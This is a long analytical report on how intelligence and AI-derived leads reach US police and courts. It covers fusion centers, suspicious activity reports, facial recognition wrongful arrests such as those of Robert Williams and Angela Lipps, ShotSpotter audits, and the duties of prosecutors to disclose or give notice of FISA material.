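A trafficker who learns that the police were waiting for a truck may work out who told them. In a Georgia case, a state trooper testified that he wanted the driver to think it was an ordinary traffic stop because an informant's identity was at stake. Secrecy also protects surveillance methods. If traffickers learn which phones the NSA can intercept, they will stop using them, and the intelligence agencies may stop sharing information with police. Police may want to seize a shipment and keep listening to the people who sent it. If they couldn't hide the source of the lead, they might have to let the drugs through. One former prosecutor told Human Rights Watch that parallel construction was acceptable if it kept 100 kilograms of drugs off the streets.

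These are good reasons to mislead a suspect at the roadside, but much weaker reasons to mislead a prosecutor or judge, because courts already have ways to handle secrets. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), which Litt cited in defence of the practice, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may sometimes withhold an informant's name. But it told judges to weigh that interest against the defendant's need for the information, and it overturned Roviaro's conviction because the government should have disclosed the name in his case. Since 1980, the Classified Information Procedures Act has let judges approve edited copies or summaries of classified evidence.

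Litt's better argument is that a criminal trial exists to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and that a defendant has no right to challenge surveillance that did not lead to the evidence. That is largely correct as law, but somebody still has to decide whether the surveillance did. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked at the Special Operations Division, said his colleagues were very careful to obey the law, and that the real problem was how much the law allowed. If he is right, the government would seldom lose evidence by telling a judge where a lead came from.

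### Does Section 702 data feed workplace raids?

In April 2026, during the debate over renewing Section 702, Just Security's *Is the Government Using Counterterrorism Surveillance Tools to Surveil American Companies?* suggested that intelligence might be guiding immigration raids. In its scenario, a Mexican worker at a meatpacking plant in Arkansas phones home every weekend. An intelligence agency targets his relatives in Mexico, the FBI searches the results for information about him, and ICE receives his address, his work schedule and the names of his coworkers. ICE then raids the plant and credits an anonymous tip.

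The worker is hypothetical, and the suggestion is unproven. The article bases it on raids that seemed "suspiciously accurate", a 2024 law that requires the agencies to use Section 702 data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States, and the DEA's record of hiding tips. It cites no document, witness or case showing that Section 702 data led to a raid.

Accurate raids have simpler explanations, since ICE already has software that extracts addresses from government records and a tip line that anyone can call. The FBI step in the scenario is also doubtful, because the bureau receives raw messages for only a small share of targets, and a meatpacker's relatives would not normally be among them. The NSA or the CIA would be more likely to hold their calls.

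On the other hand, the usual safeguards would probably not reveal such a programme. An undocumented worker is not a U.S. person, so searches for him would not appear in the published counts of U.S. person queries. People have less chance to learn about investigative methods in deportation cases than in criminal trials, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the exclusionary rule generally doesn't apply in deportation cases. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring here than it would be in a criminal case. An ICE file carrying the legal warning required on FISA material passed to law enforcement would be evidence for the theory, but nobody has produced one.

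## What have fusion centers shown about sharing between intelligence agencies and local police?

In the tips described so far, one agency told another what to look for. Fusion centers are state or local offices for pooling information, where staff from federal, state and local agencies work in the same room and many can log in to the same databases. The centers have existed for about two decades, and audits, hacks, leaks and a few lawsuits have revealed a good deal about what happens to information there.

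### Why states built them, and who runs them

In April 2001 an Oklahoma state trooper stopped Nawaf al-Hazmi for speeding, gave him a ticket and let him go. The CIA had known for over a year that he had links to al-Qaeda. Five months later he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. After September 11, officials wanted to make sure that federal agencies and patrol officers could share what they knew with each other.

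States opened most of the centers in the following decade, and there were 80 by 2022. No single law created the network or defined its job, as the Brennan Center for Justice points out in *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), a critical study that draws on audits, surveys and leaked documents. State and local governments run the centers and staff them mainly with their own police. The National Guard, emergency managers, health agencies and selected private companies can also send staff. Federal grants supplied about a third of the centers' funding in 2017.

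Fusion centers are linked to the intelligence agencies through the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), which is part of the federal intelligence community and posts officers to the centers. The FBI also sends staff. Some employees with security clearances can use classified networks, including one run by the Defense Department, and work beside colleagues without clearances.

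Many places had little terrorism to investigate, so the centers widened their work to "all crimes" and then "all hazards". In a 2017 federal survey, 94 percent of centers put counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialised in it.

### How a patrol officer's report reaches the FBI

A suspicious activity report records behaviour that an officer or member of the public thinks might be connected with terrorism or another crime. Suppose a deputy in Ohio sees Dana, the furniture importer, photographing the locks on a container at a rail yard. Dana is documenting damage for an insurance claim, but the deputy doesn't know that.

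1. The deputy writes a report, and the sheriff's office sends it to the fusion center.
2. An analyst there compares it with a federal list of behaviours, which includes photographing infrastructure, and decides whether it is "reasonably indicative" of crime associated with terrorism.
3. If so, the analyst enters it in eGuardian, an unclassified FBI system that other agencies can search.
4. A Joint Terrorism Task Force checks the report against federal records, some of them classified, and either closes it or investigates.
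5. The FBI can record the outcome in eGuardian. Homeland Security and the FBI also send bulletins about threats back through the centers to local police.

The last step, telling the people who submit reports what became of them, has been weak. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Justice Department set up a formal way to do this. Without one, the deputy never learns that the photographs were for an insurer, and neither does the next officer who looks Dana up.

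Homeland Security claimed that about a third of the 100,000 reports submitted between 2010 and 2017 had a "nexus to terrorism", according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Only 2.3 percent of the 100,000 furthered an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list. The other 97,700 reports usually described people who had done nothing wrong. The low rate doesn't prove that the system is useless, since one good tip might stop an attack.

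Analysts also differed over what counted as a link to terrorism. One fusion center director told researchers that he treated any report involving "foreign nationals" as potentially serious. Software trained to rank new reports by how analysts had classified old ones would reproduce that habit along with the useful ones.

### The rule on criminal intelligence files

The main federal limit on shared police intelligence is a 1980 Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 23. The department wrote it after police intelligence units had kept files on unions, protesters and political opponents for decades. It covers shared criminal intelligence systems funded under a 1968 crime-control law, and many police agencies have adopted it voluntarily.

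Such a system may hold information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to it. Reasonable suspicion means there are enough facts for a trained investigator to believe there is a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a definable crime. This is the standard police must meet to stop and question someone in the street, and it is well below probable cause. The rule also bars information about political, religious or social views unless it directly relates to crime, and requires operators to review or delete entries within five years.

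Part 23 also requires operators to label each entry with the agency that submitted it and the level of confidence in it, and to record who received it, when and why. This matters for AI-derived leads because a shared file on Dana would have to include much of what a short tip leaves out.

Suspicious activity reports are not held to these rules. The Justice Department tried to loosen Part 23 for them in 2008 but gave up after civil rights groups and police intelligence officials objected. Federal officials then wrote a separate standard. Justice Department officials told local police that its phrase "reasonably indicative" meant something weaker than reasonable suspicion, though the two sound similar.

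Five Americans who were, or believed they were, the subject of such reports challenged the standard in court. The FBI had visited the California home of one of them, the photographer James Prigoff, after he tried to photograph a painted gas tank that is a local landmark in Boston. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the government and accepted that officials could treat these reports as tips, separate from the criminal intelligence that Part 23 covers.

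A lower threshold for tips is defensible because police can't know whether a tip is any good before they check it. But a tip system that keeps unproven reports for years and lets thousands of people search them works much like the files the 1980 rule was meant to control.

| System | Who runs it | What it holds | Standard for entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGuardian | FBI | Suspicious activity reports | The weaker tip standard |
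| N-DEx | FBI | Over 180 million records by 2015, including some about witnesses | Part 23 |
| RISS | Six regional systems funded by the Justice Department | Criminal intelligence and investigative databases | Part 23 |
| LInX | The Navy's criminal investigators | About 570 million event records by 2015, including traffic stops and parking tickets | Part 23 |
| Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) | Homeland Security | Reports, bulletins and messages of almost any kind | Virtually no limit on the type of information |

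The Brennan Center for Justice lists LInX among the systems that operate under Part 23. A parking ticket doesn't create reasonable suspicion of a crime, so LInX can hold parking tickets under Part 23 only if ordinary police records don't count as "criminal intelligence." The rule's definition supports that reading, since it covers data that someone has evaluated and found relevant to a suspect.

### Why an AI tool may fall outside the rule

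In a hypothetical case, an analyst at the Ohio center enters Dana's number plate into a link-analysis tool, software that connects people, vehicles, phones and addresses. The tool checks plate-reader records, old traffic stops, a data broker's file and public social media. It then draws a chart and writes a paragraph suggesting that Dana may be part of a smuggling network. The analyst reads the paragraph, phones an ICE agent and closes the window.

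Part 23 limits what a project may "collect and maintain" in a criminal intelligence system. None of the four sources held an evaluated intelligence file on Dana. The tool produced something very similar in a few seconds, but nobody stored it, so nobody had to establish reasonable suspicion, add a confidence label or log the disclosure. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and a court could read the rule more broadly, because its definition of an intelligence system includes equipment used to analyse and share criminal intelligence as well as store it. The rule would apply more clearly if the analyst saved the paragraph to a shared intelligence system.

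In a 2016 survey, fusion center staff said they often shared information by email, by phone or in person, so an auditor who checked only one database would miss those exchanges.

### Which AI tools do the centers use?

Fusion centers belong to states and cities, so the federal inventories of AI tools don't cover them, and no public list covers the tools used at all 80. By 2022 some had contracts with Palantir for data analysis and with Clearview AI and Tygart Technology for face recognition, and many bought records from data brokers such as LexisNexis. The Austin center searched social media for Black Lives Matter events and wrote reports on a candlelight vigil and a meditation circle, though it isn't clear how much of the searching was automated.

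The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group that wants fusion centers to stop helping deportations, published emails about plate readers. In March 2018 an ICE employee asked for a search on a licence plate, writing, "I am only able to pull from commercial databases for now." The reply included a plate-reader report. The group argues that the centers give police data to ICE despite state and local laws meant to prevent this. The local police supplied the data and ICE supplied the plate number, so a limit on what intelligence agencies may send to police would not have affected the exchange.

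The evidence for 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns police departments, which supply much of what the centers receive. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes software that combines very large amounts of data for real-time crime centers, the rooms where police watch live feeds. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) reports that police departments are also using AI to draft reports and analyse evidence, sometimes directly from body-camera recordings. So a language model might write the first draft of the deputy's report on Dana before any analyst sees it. There is no comparable public evidence of fusion centers running language models on suspicious activity reports, although the task would suit the models.

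### What the Senate and the GAO found

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most detailed official evaluation of fusion centers in October 2012, after a two-year inquiry. Its staff read every draft intelligence report that Homeland Security's officers at the centers filed between April 2009 and April 2010.

Reviewers in Washington cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, nearly a third, because they contained nothing useful, had no connection to the department's work or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy. One draft covered a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Officials kept many cancelled drafts for a year or more, which the subcommittee thought might have violated the Privacy Act.

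Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department did publish, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and over a quarter of those appeared to duplicate information the FBI was already sharing more quickly. Most of the rest concerned ordinary crime, such as drug or cash smuggling. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot.

The Department of Homeland Security could not say how much it had spent on fusion centers, and its estimates of federal support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The subcommittee found that states had used grants meant for the centers to buy flat-screen televisions, sport utility vehicles and hidden "shirt button" cameras. Department officials had also counted centers in Wyoming and Philadelphia that did not exist.

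The GAO was less critical of the centers but had similar doubts about measurement. In 2014 it reported that their average score on Homeland Security's assessment had risen from about 77 out of 100 in 2011 to about 92 in 2013. The department still couldn't account accurately for the grant money, and its inspector general found the same problem in 2017. The scores, based largely on the centers' own reports, measure whether a center has the right policies and procedures rather than the quality of its leads.

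### What police were not told

In June 2020 hackers took 269 gigabytes of files from a company that ran websites for fusion centers. The files, known as BlueLeaks, came from 251 law enforcement agencies and covered 24 years. They included personal details of about 700,000 officers, as well as of witnesses, victims and suspects. The leak also made public thousands of bulletins that police had received, many about that summer's protests over the killing of George Floyd.

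An FBI report passed on a source's warning about a possible "Antifa" car bomb attack on the National Guard, and an FBI analyst expressed doubt about it. Minnesota's fusion center issued a bulletin that left out the doubt and presented the threat as definite. No attack took place. Maine's center forwarded federal alerts about piles of bricks supposedly left for rioters. The claim originally came from a far-right social media account that spread conspiracy theories.

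No AI was involved in either case. People removed the caveat in Minnesota, and the bricks story seemed more credible each time another agency forwarded it. A summarising tool could drop caveats far more often. It could also give a rumour a higher score by counting five copies in five databases as five separate reports. Some officials tried to debunk that summer's false warnings, but the warnings kept circulating. One center leader told researchers that if staff had to verify everything independently, they "would be sharing almost no information".

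A Boston case shows why a score should be shared along with the reasons for it. The city's fusion center keeps a gang database that gives people points, and ten points make someone a "verified" gang member. Police gave a Salvadoran teenager, Cristian Diaz Ortiz, 21 points, mostly because officers had seen him with other young people they considered gang members. Government lawyers used the record against his asylum claim, and an immigration judge relied on it. In *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), a federal appeals court sent the case back because the points system was too unreliable for the judge to rely on. The court could assess the system because the file showed how he had earned the points. If the file had contained only the word "verified", his lawyers would have had much less to challenge.

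### The exposure of the shared platform

Homeland Security shares unclassified intelligence with fusion centers mainly through the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN). One section, HSIN-Intel, is for vetted government intelligence staff. On 15 March 2023, a contractor unfamiliar with the system changed the section's permissions to "everyone" while trying to fix a warning banner. All HSIN users, including private companies and foreign partners, could then open it. HSIN had nearly 150,000 registered users in 2020. Nobody noticed the mistake until staff studied usage figures in May.

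An internal inquiry attached to *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) found that people without permission had viewed 439 I&A reports a total of 1,525 times. State and local users accounted for 524 views, private-sector users for 518, federal users for 437 and non-U.S. citizens for 46. Most of the government users could have gotten access by applying, so the practical harm was probably smaller than it sounds.

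Officials could produce these numbers because the system logged each view, whereas the FBI's filter tool had kept no record. Homeland Security's privacy office had judged the incident minor, apparently thinking that only users' account details were at stake. The inquiry's staff then read all 439 reports and found 13 that named individual Americans. In 12 instances, such a report lacked the correct privacy label. One report included a social media post with a police officer's home address and his relatives' dates of birth.

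Staff who wrote the reports had often labeled them wrongly because they thought only items such as social security numbers counted as personal information. The department responded by sending staff a message explaining the terms. Such errors complicate any plan to let software use labels to decide who sees what.

The public learned of the exposure in September 2025, when WIRED reported on the memo, which the Brennan Center had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (Alger, 2025, *Sensitive Intel Exposed*). A more serious breach followed in late May and early June 2026, when hackers got into HSIN's servers. SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026) reported that it was not yet clear how much they had taken. The department confirmed a cyber incident, and TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* reports that the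 hackers also reached the SharePoint systems used to store shared files.

### The centers' defence

Homeland Security called the Senate subcommittee's report outdated and inaccurate. It also said the inquiry focused too narrowly on the reports officers produced and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials (Security Magazine's *Senate report investigates costly DHS fusion centers*). The full Senate Homeland Security Committee then disowned the subcommittee's findings and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" (the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*).

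The complaint about scope is fair, because the subcommittee studied what the centers sent to Washington. It accepted that they might help with local crime or disasters, but did not examine that work. Its figures are also more than 16 years old. But it did examine the terrorism cases that officials had cited as successes, and concluded that the claims did not hold up.

The best-documented success came before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when fusion centers reportedly alerted federal agencies to social media posts by far-right militants preparing for violence. FBI and Homeland Security leaders did not act on the alerts. Michael German, a former FBI agent who co-wrote the Brennan Center's study, said in PBS's *Intelligence fusion centers under scrutiny, accused of undermining civil rights* that so many false alarms had made officials less responsive. His explanation is plausible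 but unproven, and his own study offers another possibility, that bias kept officials from recognizing the threat.

Claims about ordinary crime are harder to check. One center in California said it had helped police arrest a man who threatened to shoot people at a shopping mall, but a San Jose police spokesperson publicly contradicted the claim. The center's director later said, "It's really hard to connect a specific report to an arrest". He was probably right, and the same difficulty makes it hard to trace the harm done by a bad lead.

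### What the states require

State lawmakers have done little to fill the gap. Virginia has one of the more specific laws, which requires the state police to review their center's databases every three years and remove data with no link to terrorism, applying a reasonable suspicion standard. The same law exempts the center's criminal intelligence records from the state's freedom of information act, so outsiders have to take the reviews on trust. Texas set up a council in 2011 to help the state monitor its centers. In Maine, a bill to end funding for the center passed the state house in 2021 but failed in the senate. *In Search of Oversight*, from Rutgers Law School in New Jersey, calls for a state transparency law and a "people's audit", in which civil groups would demand records of the center's spending and results.

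Federal support has become less certain. In July 2025 Homeland Security planned to cut I&A from about 1,000 employees to 275, then paused the plan after police organisations and members of Congress objected. In *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence*, the Brennan Center says I&A's reports reach tens of thousands of police, intelligence and private-sector readers, and accuses the office of often circulating shoddy information. A smaller office might circulate less of it. But I&A reviewers in Washington also cancelled those 188 drafts, and if the office cut reviewers but kept its software, fewer people would be left to stop similar drafts.

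## What happens when police act on a machine's match?

The public knows more about facial recognition than about any other kind of AI-derived lead. Police use it to investigate ordinary crimes, outside classified networks, so people they wrongly arrest can sue and obtain the records. Fusion centers run some of the searches and send the results to detectives as leads.

### How a face becomes a name

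Police submit a probe image, usually a still from a security camera, to be compared with a gallery of stored faces, often mug shots. Scientists have not agreed on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, so products differ in how many faces they return, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). An examiner looks through these candidates and, if one seems right, sends the name to the detective.

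The results of a Clearview search in an Ohio assault case included a cartoon and a photo of the basketball player Michael Jordan. Clearview pointed out that the top two results showed the attacker, who later pleaded guilty.

Michigan's state police marked their results "not probable cause" for an arrest, and many departments have a similar rule. Resemblance alone does not connect a person to the crime, since a large enough gallery of photos will usually include an innocent person who looks like the suspect in the video.

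### Why most candidates can be wrong

Suppose a gallery holds 10 million faces, and the software wrongly lists one in every million innocent people it compares. If the offender is in the gallery, the software has a 90 percent chance of listing him. On average, it will then list 10 innocent people and 0.9 offenders, so about 10 of every 11 candidates are wrong. If the offender isn't in the gallery, all the candidates are wrong, but the list looks much the same.

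These figures are invented, and real lists are usually ranked, so the top name should be right more often than one time in 11. A smaller gallery would also produce fewer false matches. With the same error rates, the St. Louis area's system, which holds about 250,000 mug shots, would list an innocent person in one search out of four. If the offender were in the gallery, about four candidates in five would be right.

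Now suppose the detectives with the 10 million faces check whether each candidate was in the city that day, and only one innocent person in 100 would pass. The check cuts the average number of innocent candidates from 10 to 0.1, while the chance that the offender is among the candidates stays at 0.9. A candidate who passes is the offender nine times out of ten.

A photo lineup is much weaker evidence, since the software picked the candidates because they resembled the offender. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, said of a witness shown such a lookalike, "Of course they're going to pick him" (The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025)).

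### Robert Williams, Detroit

After a man stole watches from a Detroit shop, a state image examiner chose Robert Williams as a lead from hundreds of photos returned by Michigan's software. She was wrong. The state relied on detectives to corroborate its leads, but Detroit police showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video. She picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020.

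Corroboration failed because the lineup, which looked like a second piece of evidence, only had the contractor judge the same resemblance again.

### Angela Lipps, Fargo

In North Dakota, a woman used a fake ID at several banks in and around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID photo through facial recognition software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo detectives asked for the result and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the banks' surveillance pictures through facial recognition (MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026)).

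The software may have correctly matched the face on the ID to Lipps, but that would not mean she was the woman at the bank counter.

West Fargo detectives decided they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. But in Fargo, prosecutors applied for a warrant and a judge found probable cause, according to FindLaw. U.S. Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of an alleged probation violation in an unrelated case, according to her lawsuit. She reached the jail in Fargo's county on 30 October, but the city's police did not know she was there until 5 December (Prairie Public (2026)). Bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and she was released on Christmas Eve.

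Prosecutors and a judge had reviewed the case without catching the mistake. A record of which picture the software had searched could have exposed it. Fargo's police usually send surveillance pictures to the state's fusion center, but KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that they skipped that step. When they did submit the pictures, in March 2026, other people came to their attention.

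Lipps sued for $10 million in September (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). The city has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How many wrongful arrests are known?

The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented Robert Williams, lists 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match (Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*). Three of them were arrested in 2025: Trevis Williams in New York in April, Lipps in July and Beau Burgess in Orlando in August. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

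The list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a bad cheque in 2024. Adding him makes 15. The total is 16 with Jason Vernau, a Miami man whom the software identified correctly from a video of him cashing a legitimate cheque. His bank had sent police the wrong clip. (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth case, but he is already on the ACLU's list.)

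None of these 16 arrests happened in 2026, but this is weak evidence of improvement because cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU's fourteenth case, went to jail in 2021. The main development of 2026 has been in the courts. In November a federal judge refused to dismiss Vizcay Osorio's suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage.

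Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The best products now show much smaller differences, according to Biometric Update, but police don't always use the best products or clear photos.

### What drops out of the file

The lead against Kimberlee Williams lost detail each time someone passed it on. After a series of bank frauds in Maryland, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. She lived in Oklahoma.

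The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case, which made a resemblance look like an earlier police finding. Williams spent six months in jail.

A detective who gets one name instead of the whole list has no reason to suspect that the software found several similar faces. The Washington Post found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Seeing the whole list doesn't prevent every mistake, though. In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints near the top of a computer's list.

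For its 2024 investigation, The Washington Post asked more than 100 police departments for records, and 30 supplied arrest reports and warrants from more than 1,000 cases. Reporters compared these with court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. Most had not known that police had used the software. In some reports, officers wrote that they had identified suspects through "investigative means", and a Louisiana detective attributed a match to "a credible source". Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to each result asking officers not to document it.

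The most detailed figures come from Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only one in 16 of the people arrested learned about the software. The true share may be higher, since reporters couldn't reach everyone and police sometimes used the software only to find a known suspect's social media accounts. But the departments that refused to hand over records may disclose even less.

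The newspaper's 2025 investigation examined whether police had corroborated their matches. Of 40 departments that shared records, 23 gave enough detail to tell, and 15 of those, including Florence, had arrested people without independent evidence.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and settled his case in June 2024 without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years. These are its main terms:

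- Police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match plus a lineup. They need other independent and reliable evidence.
- A match alone doesn't justify holding a photo lineup. The lineup may not include the photo that the software found, and the officer running it must not know who the suspect is.
- Detectives may request searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, using still images.
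- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The lead report must accompany any warrant request for the person it names, and prosecutors must receive it if charges follow.
- The department had to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about those without independent evidence.

The lineup rules would have stopped the arrest of Williams. Fargo adopted its own rules in March 2026, after the Lipps case. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may send pictures only to approved intelligence centers, including the state's fusion center, and may not borrow another police force's software. A supervisor must check for independent evidence before a case goes to prosecutors.

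The two departments ask for different records:

| Does the required record include... | Detroit | Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| The picture that was searched? | Yes | Not listed |
| How many results came back? | Yes | Yes, as the number of leads |
| Other photos of the same person in the gallery? | Yes, their number and dates | Not listed |
| The similarity score? | No | Not listed |
| The other candidates? | No | Not listed |
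| The independent evidence? | Yes | Yes |

Detroit's question about other photos is useful because if the gallery holds five pictures of a man and the software returned only one, its failure to return the other four is a reason to doubt the match. Fargo's officers are supposed to submit every probe image from an incident, which would help prevent another case like Lipps's. But the list of details for their reports still doesn't include which image produced the match.

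### What police gain

Police say facial recognition has helped them solve many difficult cases, including some from the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Federal investigators of the attack also collected phone location data and social media posts, and won more than 1,200 convictions. In Miami, the investigations that used the software led to more than 50 convictions, though the figures don't show how many would have failed without it.

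Sixteen known errors are few compared with the thousands of searches in Miami alone, but neither number gives an error rate. The software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. Nobody has independently tested it the way police normally use it, with blurry stills and an officer choosing from the list of possible matches.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones and an algorithm to detect possible gunfire, and an employee listens to each recording before the company alerts police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all the alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

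The other 90 percent were not necessarily false alarms, since a gunman can leave before police arrive. The company, SoundThinking, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit measured how police used the system, not how accurate it was. That is fair, and the system could still help find shootings that nobody reports. A Brookings study that the inspector general cited found that residents called 911 about only 12.4 percent of shootings in Washington. But the police department's records were too poor to show whether the alerts were worth the money.

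The alerts also changed how some officers treated people. The inspector general found 1,366 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any particular alert. Many of those sampled referred instead to how often alerts occurred in the area, which officers had treated as a reason to suspect people nearby.

### What carries over to classified tools

No comparable error data are public for the classified tools that rank or search intercepted messages. The same arithmetic still applies to any search of a very large collection for a rare kind of person. Officials can also drop a caveat from an intelligence tip as easily as the bank investigator did in Maryland.

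The rates for face searches and gunshot alerts can't show how often a model wrongly labels Dana's emails as evidence of smuggling. An intelligence analyst may know much more about a target than a detective knows about a face on a video, which could make errors rarer. But the errors may also be harder to disprove. Lipps had bank records to show that she was in Tennessee, while Dana would struggle to disprove a vague claim of links to an arms broker.

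Face-matching errors usually came to light after the arrested person, a lawyer or a reporter found out about the software. Police who receive a classified tip may be ordered to leave it out of the file, as DEA agents were. The absence of known wrongful arrests from classified tools is therefore weak evidence that the tools are accurate.

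## Can a defendant find out that intelligence or AI produced the lead?

Suppose prosecutors charge Dana, the furniture importer, with customs fraud. Dana's lawyer receives the container's inspection report, the shipping papers and some photographs of chairs. The file starts with the inspection at the port and omits the FBI agent's phone call, the intercepted email that led to the call, and any software that picked out the email. To learn about them, the lawyer needs either a rule that requires prosecutors to disclose them or a good enough reason to ask.

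### What prosecutors have to hand over

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets defendants ask for their own relevant written statements and documents the government holds that are material to preparing the defence. Dana wrote the email to the Istanbul supplier, so on its face the rule covers it, however the government got its copy.

The rule applies only if the prosecutor knows about the email or could find it with due diligence, and a prosecutor who never heard about the phone call has little reason to look. The rule also exempts reports and memoranda that government agents write while investigating a case. A written tip would often be exempt, and a language model's summary of Dana's emails probably would be too, if an agent had asked for it.

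The Constitution adds a duty that overrides the exemption. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defendant if there is a reasonable probability that it would change the outcome. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court extended this duty to helpful evidence known to the police on the case. But most leads point towards guilt. A summary that calls Dana a smuggler doesn't help Dana's defence, though a note that the software had ranked another importer higher might. The prosecutor decides whether evidence must be disclosed, usually without hearing from the defence.

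FBI staff search for this kind of material. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 1,081 searches of Section 702 data that used Americans' identifiers to meet discovery duties in the year to November 2025. Staff opened results from 245 of them. There were 113 such searches the year before and 17 the year before that. A search for Dana's address should find the email, but it won't find the phone call, so a prosecutor could read the email and still not know that it started the case.

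Rule 16 may also be no help to a defendant who wants to challenge a search. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court read "defence" in the rule as the defendant's answer to the government's case at trial. Some courts have therefore refused requests for material that would only help get evidence excluded, though the federal appeals court for the western states allowed such a request in *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016). Dana's lawyer could be refused on this ground, because how officers chose the container has no bearing on whether the declared value was false.

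### How far "derived from" reaches

FISA's notice duty is stronger because it applies whether or not the information helps the defendant. If the government intends to use information "obtained or derived from" FISA surveillance against someone whose messages it collected, it must tell that person and the court. State prosecutors have the same duty. The defendant can then ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

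The statute doesn't define "derived from". On a broad reading, the false value derives from Dana's email because officers would not otherwise have opened the container. Just Security's *Concealing Surveillance*, a critical article from about 2023, raises the possibility that the Justice Department uses a much narrower reading, under which evidence might count as derived only if agents expressly relied on the surveillance when they applied for a warrant. On that reading, Dana would not be told about the surveillance, because customs officers need no warrant at the border.

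That reading is a guess, but the department has taken a similarly restrictive position in public. In *United States v. Osseily*, it argued that it need not notify a defendant who, in its view, would lose a motion to exclude the evidence. Under that argument, prosecutors who believed that a routine inspection would have uncovered the chairs anyway could in effect decide Dana's motion before Dana could file it. In 2016, the department sent its prosecutors 32 pages of guidance on "derived from", which it has refused to publish.

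### How the first Section 702 notices came about

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they expected the government to collect their calls and emails with people abroad. The Supreme Court threw the case out in February 2013 because the challengers couldn't show that the government had collected any of their communications. They had warned that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The Court answered that the government would have to notify anyone it prosecuted with Section 702 information, who could then challenge the surveillance. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, who represented the government, had given the same assurance in his brief.

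The law was then more than four years old, and prosecutors had never given anyone such a notice. According to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation* (Reagan, 2023), a history from the federal courts' research agency, Verrilli learned after Edward Snowden's leaks that summer that the department's practice didn't match what he had told the justices. National security prosecutors had long used a narrower definition of "derived from" for FISA surveillance than for ordinary criminal wiretaps.

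The difference mattered most when the government used a suspect's messages, collected under Section 702, to get an individual FISA order. It could then tell the defendant only about the order. Verrilli persuaded the department to change this. In December 2013 it told senators that information from an individual order could also derive from earlier Section 702 collection, and that defendants should hear about both "in appropriate cases".

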